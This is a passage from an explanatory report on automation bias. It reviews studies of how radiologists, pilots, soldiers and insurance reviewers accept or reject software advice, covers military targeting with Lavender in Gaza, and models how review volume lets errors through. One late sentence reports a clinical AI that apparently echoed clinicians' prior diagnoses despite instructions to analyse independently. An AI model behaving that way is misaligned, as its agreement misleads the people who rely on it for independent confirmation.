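Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a more realistic simulator, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, according to Aviation Today.

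### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Doctors have used software to read scans and heart tracings for decades, so many medical studies have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed this research and found that decision support usually improved overall performance. But wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no advice. The increase is relative, so if doctors misjudged 20% of a set of cases unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. The 26% estimate pools only four studies.

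In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting ratings to them, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

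| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. When the suggestions were correct, these radiologists did hardly better than beginners. Their experience made a noticeable difference only when a suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that looked at average results with a reliable system might not notice which of its staff could catch an error.

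These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions raised accuracy above its normal level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study that also measured how accurate 223 health professionals were without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

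### Why mistakes get through

One explanation, from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is that people have limited attention and take it away from whatever seems to be going well. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The flight experiment fits this well, since the joystick needed constant work and the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges. But distraction can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the four studies behind Goddard's estimate, people had only one task and still followed wrong advice.

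Checking also seems less worthwhile when a machine is more reliable. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches eight out of ten mistakes. If the machine is wrong in one case out of ten, a reviewer spends about two hours for each mistake caught. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, that rises to about 21 hours. A reviewer who responds by skimming isn't necessarily lazy, and might even be using the time well if a mistake does little harm. When a mistake means a bombed house, 21 hours of checking is well worth it, but the reviewer still goes through a long run of checks that find nothing, and gets little practice at recognising mistakes.

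People defer more to a machine's output when it is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reading a gauge takes a second, but confirming that a man belongs to an armed group might take days. Short deadlines have much the same effect because they leave time for only the quickest checks. Even an attentive reviewer will miss the likely mistake if the quick check can't detect it, as with the 20-second check that a target in Gaza was male.

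Some of the causes are social. Skitka told Aviation Today that people put in less effort when they share a task, and seem to do the same when their teammate is a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Agreeing with it is also easier to defend, because a reviewer can share the blame for following the software's mistake but is personally responsible for wrongly overruling it.

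### When people reject good advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people read the applications of past business students and predicted how well each had done. Some first did 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true result alongside their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

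The model was more accurate than people in every study. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. They forgave a person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by the model. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who stops trusting a satnav after one bad route but would excuse the same misjudgement of their own.

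Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm if they haven't seen it fail. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

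weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise their guess by nine pounds if the advice came from an algorithm and by six if it came from other people. Both groups moved too little, because averaging one's own guess with a stranger's, which means a weight of 0.5, is usually more accurate.

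People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on the algorithm than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than themselves. Evidence from medicine suggests that aversion is far from universal. A 2019 study had concluded that patients always prefer a human provider to an AI, but Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) showed that its data supported this only when the two performed equally well. When people knew that the AI had done better, they preferred the AI.

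Feedback probably explains much of the difference between aversion and automation bias, because people who rarely learn that the software was wrong have little reason to become averse to it. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice case, so they noticed the model's errors. The students in the flight simulator received no such correction during the main trials. Most of the reviewers in the cases described earlier also got little feedback. Israeli officers said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects, and insurers hear about few wrong denials because few patients appeal.

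People can still come to distrust a machine when its errors are obvious or its false alarms are frequent. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of soft-block warnings at once, although the machine was correct.

### Are people with AI better than either alone?

A reviewer can accept bad advice from an AI in one case and reject good advice in the next. Experiments measure the net effect by comparing how the person performs alone, how the AI performs alone and how the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

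Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On this measure, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than about 74% of those without it. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Using only the stronger of the two would usually have been more accurate.

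People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, in which the tasks differed but the screen layout, pool of participants and accuracy of the AI were the same. The first three rows below are the team's results. The rest are calculated assuming that people and AI make mistakes independently, and that people keep any answer on which both agree.

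| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases in which only one of them is right | 48% | 36% |
| How often the person backs the right one in those cases | 60% | 86% |
| How often the stronger one is right in those cases | 69% | 61% |

People who were good at identifying birds could evidently tell when the AI had made a mistake. People who could barely recognise a fake review were also poor judges of the AI's answers, and would have done better to accept them all. Catching errors seems to depend largely on being able to do the task oneself. A reviewer who can't do it introduces errors when the system is good, and gives little protection when the system is bad.

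An organization may still have good reason to keep the reviewer when the software is more accurate on average. Average accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and a reviewer may be there to prevent a few terrible ones. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that there may also be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge. In war and insurance, outsiders rarely know whether the person or the software is more accurate, because organizations seldom publish the comparison.

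In nearly all the decision tasks in these experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. People usually approve targets and insurance denials this way too. People and AI together did worse on decision tasks than on creative ones, such as writing text or making images.

### Do language models change the pattern?

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older software that made predictions or sorted things into categories. In October 2026 the same team updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering only generative AI, mainly the technology behind chatbots. The update drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

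The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, compared with 1,955 for the first, because few of the papers tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Still, the close match with the earlier results suggests that the basic problem has persisted despite a large change in technology.

Doctors can fail to benefit from a chatbot's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half the physicians had access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary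 Care Consultations* reports that a later trial on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement.

Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized trial in which a leading model's errors significantly biased physicians' diagnoses. Chatbots may make automation bias worse because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

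Results from actual or realistic clinical work are more encouraging. In a trial of a model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model made up) in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists who oversaw the model identified most of these and made fewer errors overall than those who worked without it. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5% may be too low, since it counts only the mistakes that cardiologists noticed. Even so, the trial shows that qualified people can supervise a language model well when they know the subject and have the patient's records.

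In another trial, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments, and researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying its output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that the notes of doctors who had the output were nearly impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because a few wrong diagnoses would hardly alter the overall pattern of the notes.

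Language models can also explain their answers, but this doesn't necessarily make checking easier. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But an explanation can raise average performance by persuading people to accept advice that is usually right, which could also lead them to accept the occasional wrong answer. Recent studies summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that explanations did not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations.

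*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that studies often find language models diagnose as accurately as physicians or better. If the pattern in Vaccaro's analyses holds, models will help people more on average as they become more accurate, but fewer people will be good enough to know when to overrule them.

### The hundredth case of the day

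An experiment usually lasts an hour or two and participants know that someone is studying them, whereas radiologists, claims reviewers and intelligence analysts do the same work for years, mostly unobserved. It is hard to say how far the laboratory figures apply to them, partly because some of these differences would help people catch mistakes and others would make them miss more.

An experiment must include frequent mistakes to measure how often people catch them. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. At an error rate of 1%, the 27 radiologists would have seen only about 11 wrong suggestions between them, fewer than one each. Frequent mistakes should make people more suspicious, so the study may understate how easily a rare one gets through. On the other hand, participants may have been less careful because no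 patient would suffer, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

Tiredness and routine probably make professionals worse at checking than fresh volunteers. People are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they are doing several things at once and they are at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. All three conditions are common in hospitals and military headquarters. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias could become a concern in breast screening because the work is so repetitive. Even during the experiment, the radiologists read mammograms faster as they went on, though practice may partly explain this.

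In ordinary medical work, machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis on heart tracings. One study looked at cases where the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%, according to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine. They caught errors much more often than the radiologists in the experiment did. A doctor can quickly check the printed diagnosis against the tracing, and many have learned to distrust it.

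Target approval and insurance review often lack those advantages, because the evidence takes longer to check and the reviewer seldom finds out who was right. The laboratory studies also leave out pressure from superiors. In the Gaza war, some officers were shouted at for more targets, and NaviHealth measured how often its case managers agreed with the software. Such pressure would probably make people overrule the software less often than they do in experiments.

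## Do soldiers defer to targeting software or distrust it?

The few military experiments found little sign that soldiers defer blindly to software. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about half as often as comparable civilians did. Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore an AI's labels, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the recommendation came from software than when it came from a human officer. Yet Israeli officers who served in the Gaza war described approving names from the Lavender software after about 20 seconds each. Most of the difference is probably due to orders, pressure for targets and the length of the list, which the experiments largely left out.

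### Friend or enemy?

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether planes belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with parts of the plane hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a "team member" and could then change their answer. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and was either extensively tested or still in testing. About half the recommendations were wrong.

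The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results of their statistical model roughly matched this. After advice from an AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25% for people with scores in between, and was 16% for people with the highest score.

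The drop at the highest scores is the weakest part of the result. The 16% appears to be the statistical model's prediction for a perfect score, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Few people came close to that level, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The figures also count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure how far advice swayed people, which isn't quite the same as how often people trusted it too much.

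Participants did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser that had supposedly been tested extensively. Those who did better in practice changed their answers less often.

### How West Point cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study tested whether future officers would rely on software more because they expect to fight at high speed, or would be more careful with it because of their training.

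Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
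| Kept their first answer after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice and account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. In these figures, both groups followed wrong advice at about twice the headline rates, but cadets still did so less than half as often as civilians.

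The rates for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call this rejection algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But only about half the rounds had correct advice, so the highest possible rate was roughly 50%, and both groups came close to it. The counts make sense only if they include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. This probably happened often, since cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the 45% rate is poor evidence that cadets distrust software.

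Cadets paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI than to a human analyst. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

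The experiment can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 72% of them were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52% of their practice rounds right. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but cadets and civilians may differ in ways that nobody measured. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

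The test could not detect omission errors either. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them a position to defend. An officer working through a list of suspects, by contrast, sees the software's suggestion first and may have no opinion of his own about the person.

### Labels that made no difference

In an experiment funded by the Australian Army, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a crosshair with a mouse, as if operating a remote gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In the clips, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainees were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips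 had labels like those an AI vision program produces, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly, whether the labels were right or wrong. Correct labels could have helped with the sharper footage. Converted to probabilities, the estimates for those clips imply that trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When the stranger had a camera and posed no threat, they chose correctly only about 29% of the time and shot the stranger the other 71%.

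With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have raised that 29% to about 38% or lowered it to about 22%. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The warning can't be a complete explanation, because the students in the flight simulator experiment also knew their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong prompts. A more likely reason is that the trainees could see the stranger for themselves and had nothing else to do, while the students were also busy with a joystick.

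### A replica of a real targeting system

The experiment closest to the Gaza war used Israeli military personnel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants took a survey with simulated decisions, in which they assessed intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

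*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest for strikes involving heavy harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

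The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence on whether they check either one properly, because the main comparison is between the two sources. If participants approved 90% of strikes proposed by human officers and 80% of those proposed by software, that would count as aversion to the software, even though they approved most of its proposals. If many of the approved targets were wrong, their approval would still be a weak safeguard.

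Closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement either. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. Explanations would protect civilians if they helped officers spot bad targets. But if they mainly made officers more comfortable with the software, officers might approve more strikes without choosing better targets.

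### The Patriot and Vincennes disasters

Real crews have made fatal mistakes both by relying on a machine and by disregarding one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in total. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles had failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. The accidents are an imperfect example of automation bias, because the crews' organization had encouraged them to rely on the machine.

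On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Some of them may have misread the display or failed to look at it, rather than seeing the correct information and rejecting it.

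In all three incidents, the people who fired believed they faced an attack. This suggests that fear can matter more than their general attitude to machines. A frightened crew may accept a reading that confirms the threat and overlook one that contradicts it. An experiment that measures average trust in software would not detect this, particularly if its participants are in no danger.

### Can the experiments and the testimony from Gaza both be right?

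One way to resolve the conflict is to doubt the testimony. Citing the Washington Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The army also insists that trained people make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

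The Post heard of checks lasting from three minutes to five hours, but also of attacks with no corroboration, so its reporting doesn't rule out the short checks.

People may also behave differently in a survey, where nobody will die and it is easier to be principled about a machine. Officers in Gaza worked long hours after an attack that had killed people they knew. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, which cites tables in the Israeli study, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, wartime anger could have raised approvals whether the target came from a person or a program, but it would not explain why officers spent so little time on Lavender's names in particular.

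Some people who approved strikes may not have known that software was involved, since reports to top commanders reportedly didn't show it. Participants in the Israeli experiment could distrust the software only because the researchers told them where the information came from. A commander who is equally wary of AI can't apply that caution without knowing that AI was used.

The best-supported explanation is that many officers were following orders. RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts. But officers said they could adopt Lavender's lists without further checks only after the army gave permission. That timing points mainly to decisions by superiors, because individual psychology wouldn't change on the day a new rule came in.

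An officer under such rules could privately distrust Lavender and still approve its names. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that, for military AI in general, the senior people who write standard procedures are at fault if those procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams instead of individuals.

Automation bias can also influence the orders themselves. The commanders who relaxed the checks may have trusted the 90% figure from the sample too much. Their view of human review may also have mattered, since the commander of Unit 8200 had described people as a "bottleneck" in producing targets, according to Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Some officers do seem to have trusted the software. B., who described the 20-second checks, preferred a statistical system to the judgement of a grieving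 soldier, while most participants in the Israeli experiment had the opposite preference.

The number of decisions matters too. Participants made ten decisions in the aircraft test and 12 in the Australian one, while Lavender's list reached 37,000 names. An officer quoted in the AI Incident Database said that after each target, "You have another 36,000 waiting." The table shows how long a hypothetical team of 20 officers, each working ten hours a day, would take to check every name once.

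| Time per name | Total work | Time for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 day |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 9 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 2.5 years |

The army didn't need to check the whole list at once, but if commanders wanted hundreds of targets a day, five hours of work on each would have required a huge staff. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that many targets and short deadlines leave little room for careful review. Lavender's reported accuracy may have made careful review less likely still. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. The AI in Kahn and colleagues' own test was wrong half the time, so the test could not measure how people respond to a system they believe is right 90% of the time.

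Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI increasingly determines which options reach a commander for approval. Even a commander who carefully rejects a bad suggestion may never see better options that the software left out. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Officers who distrust targeting software may still approve many strikes, because the software can produce so many targets. Shereshevsky considers this scale a more profound risk than automation bias, though that view rests on theory and not on the experiment. In one of Shereshevsky's illustrations, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers accepted every target from the analysts but only one in ten from the software, they would still approve 1,825 of the software's targets a year, about 18 times as many as the analysts could supply.

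## What would make human approval a real check?

To catch a machine's mistakes, a reviewer needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge that evidence, the authority to refuse and no penalty for refusing. Many of the reviewers described so far lacked at least two of these. In trials, remedies such as warning people or having them decide before they see the machine's advice have mostly brought modest gains. These remedies don't make up for a lack of time, so an organization that keeps adding cases can take more wrongful actions even if its software improves and a person checks every case.

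### What a reviewer needs

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls nominal review "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to judge independently. The table applies these conditions to the three fields.

| | Targeting | Insurance | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to trace the intelligence behind each name | Enough to read the patient's file | Often too short for any person, so some checks must be automatic |
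| Independent evidence | A recent image, or a source other than the score | The therapist's notes, or a call to the nursing home | A total calculated from a separate price feed |
| Skill | Could identify a fighter without the software | Has treated similar patients | Knows what a normal order looks like |
| Authority | Can take a target off the list | Can extend care past the predicted date | Can stop the program without asking |
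| No penalty | No quota for targets | No goal for matching the software | No blame for stopping over a false alarm |

Giving reviewers more time does little good unless they also have independent evidence. A planner with an extra hour might still have approved the school in Minab as a target if the file held only the old database entry and an old image. The Citigroup trader did check the order's total, but that figure depended on the same failed price feed.

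Penalties for refusing can exist even if nobody intends them. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders may follow the software to protect their careers.

Paperwork can have the same effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that make staff justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, while agreeing with the software takes no extra work. This arrangement is probably a mistake, because in an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would make the effort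 more equal.

Reviewers should also be able to say that they can't tell. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with AI advice withheld judgement 7% of the time. They were also more likely to override wrong advice, which suggests that reviewers check more carefully when they have something to lose by being wrong.

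### How better software can lead to more wrongful actions

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses a simple model of review, which in plain words is:

errors that get through = volume × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The time available for each case depends on staffing:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes worked per reviewer

Suppose an organization has ten reviewers who each work 400 minutes a day. Its old software proposes 100 cases a day, so each case gets 40 minutes. New software makes fewer than half as many mistakes per case but proposes ten times as many cases. The first two columns of figures show what happens if the organization acts on every case its reviewers approve. The other two show what happens if it keeps the volume at 100 cases a day or hires enough reviewers to keep spending 40 minutes on each case.

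| | Old software | New software | New software, old volume | New software, 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per case | 40 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors caught per day | 7 | 8 | 2.8 | 28 |
| Errors that get through | 3 | 32 | 1.2 | 12 |

With the new software and the same staff, wrongful actions rise from 3 a day to 32, although a person still approves each one. The software's error rate would have to fall below 0.4% to bring the number back to 3 without more staff or fewer cases. Hiring 90 more reviewers would help a lot but still leave four times as many wrongful actions as before the new software.

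Managers could easily miss the tenfold rise in wrongful actions unless they count those actions. Their reviewers catch 8 errors a day instead of 7, and as Naito points out, an organization responds to the errors it observes. The share of approved cases that are wrong also stays at about 3.2%, assuming reviewers never reject a correct case.

The example assumes that people catch fewer errors when they have less time. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (2014), which studied US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The analysis covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal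 to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

The figures don't apply to a 20-second check, because no software was proposing the patents and the examiners spent 19 hours on an average application. But the reason for the leniency probably still applies. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the patent office presumes an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a fault tends to grant it. A targeting officer who has to find a reason to reject a name is in the same position.

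Hiring more reviewers can't keep up for long if the number of cases grows by a steady percentage. Naito calculates that at growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. His model is meant for fields such as patents and scientific publishing, where anyone can submit work. Armies and insurers have an easier problem, because they decide how many targets to attack or requests to deny.

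### Is a weak check better than none?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do this checking, and that the promise that they will makes it easier to adopt algorithms that nobody should be using.

For the first flaw, Green cites evidence from police and courts as well as laboratories. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overruled risk scores that recommended release, which increased the number of people in detention. He also sees a contradiction in a government adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

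Green's example of the second flaw is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lay with the people who chose to use such a system, and that the rule requiring human review helped protect them.

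Even a weak check can catch some errors. Green acknowledges that staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In Texas, physicians approved more than half of the Medicare requests that had failed WISeR's first step. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that AI-assisted social science failed less often when people had to approve each stage before seeing the results, although the study did not measure how carefully they checked. Green himself doesn't want algorithms to act without human reviewers.

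In the volume model, which side is right depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches and how much the number of cases grows. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors reduces wrongful actions by a fifth if nothing else changes. But if having a reviewer leads the organization to process over 25% more cases, more errors get through than with no reviewer at the old volume. If the reviewer catches half the errors, volume would have to more than double for this to happen.

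This supports Green's argument in targeting and insurance. Few armies would openly let software choose which houses to bomb, and few insurers would say that a program ends patients' care. A reviewer's signature makes the system acceptable, so if weak checks were ruled out, armies and insurers might use the software much less. The reply is stronger where an organization would use the software even without a reviewer.

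Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Developers would test how people and the software perform together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case. An army is unlikely to publish its results, but it could run the same tests. Kahn is more hopeful about armed forces than Green is about civilian agencies, because armed forces use testing, doctrine and training to control how their people work. That control can also weaken a check, as it did when the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists.

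### Do people check better if they decide first?

People who give their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews the evidence, says that making people commit to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three ways of forcing them to reflect reduced the AI's influence.

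*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how the method can work with a good system. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Only 13 of the 46 followed a disagreement with the AI, but the counts imply that when clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they followed its advice roughly a third of the time. The figures don't include clinicians who saw the AI's answer from the start, so they can't show how much deciding first contributed.

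The method has drawbacks. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the prompts that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. Reviewers with a long queue might type any answer to get to the next screen. A language model can also copy the reviewer's answer. In a trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians gave their diagnosis first, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently. Their answers still appeared to influence its own, so its agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

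### Do warnings, training and explanations help?

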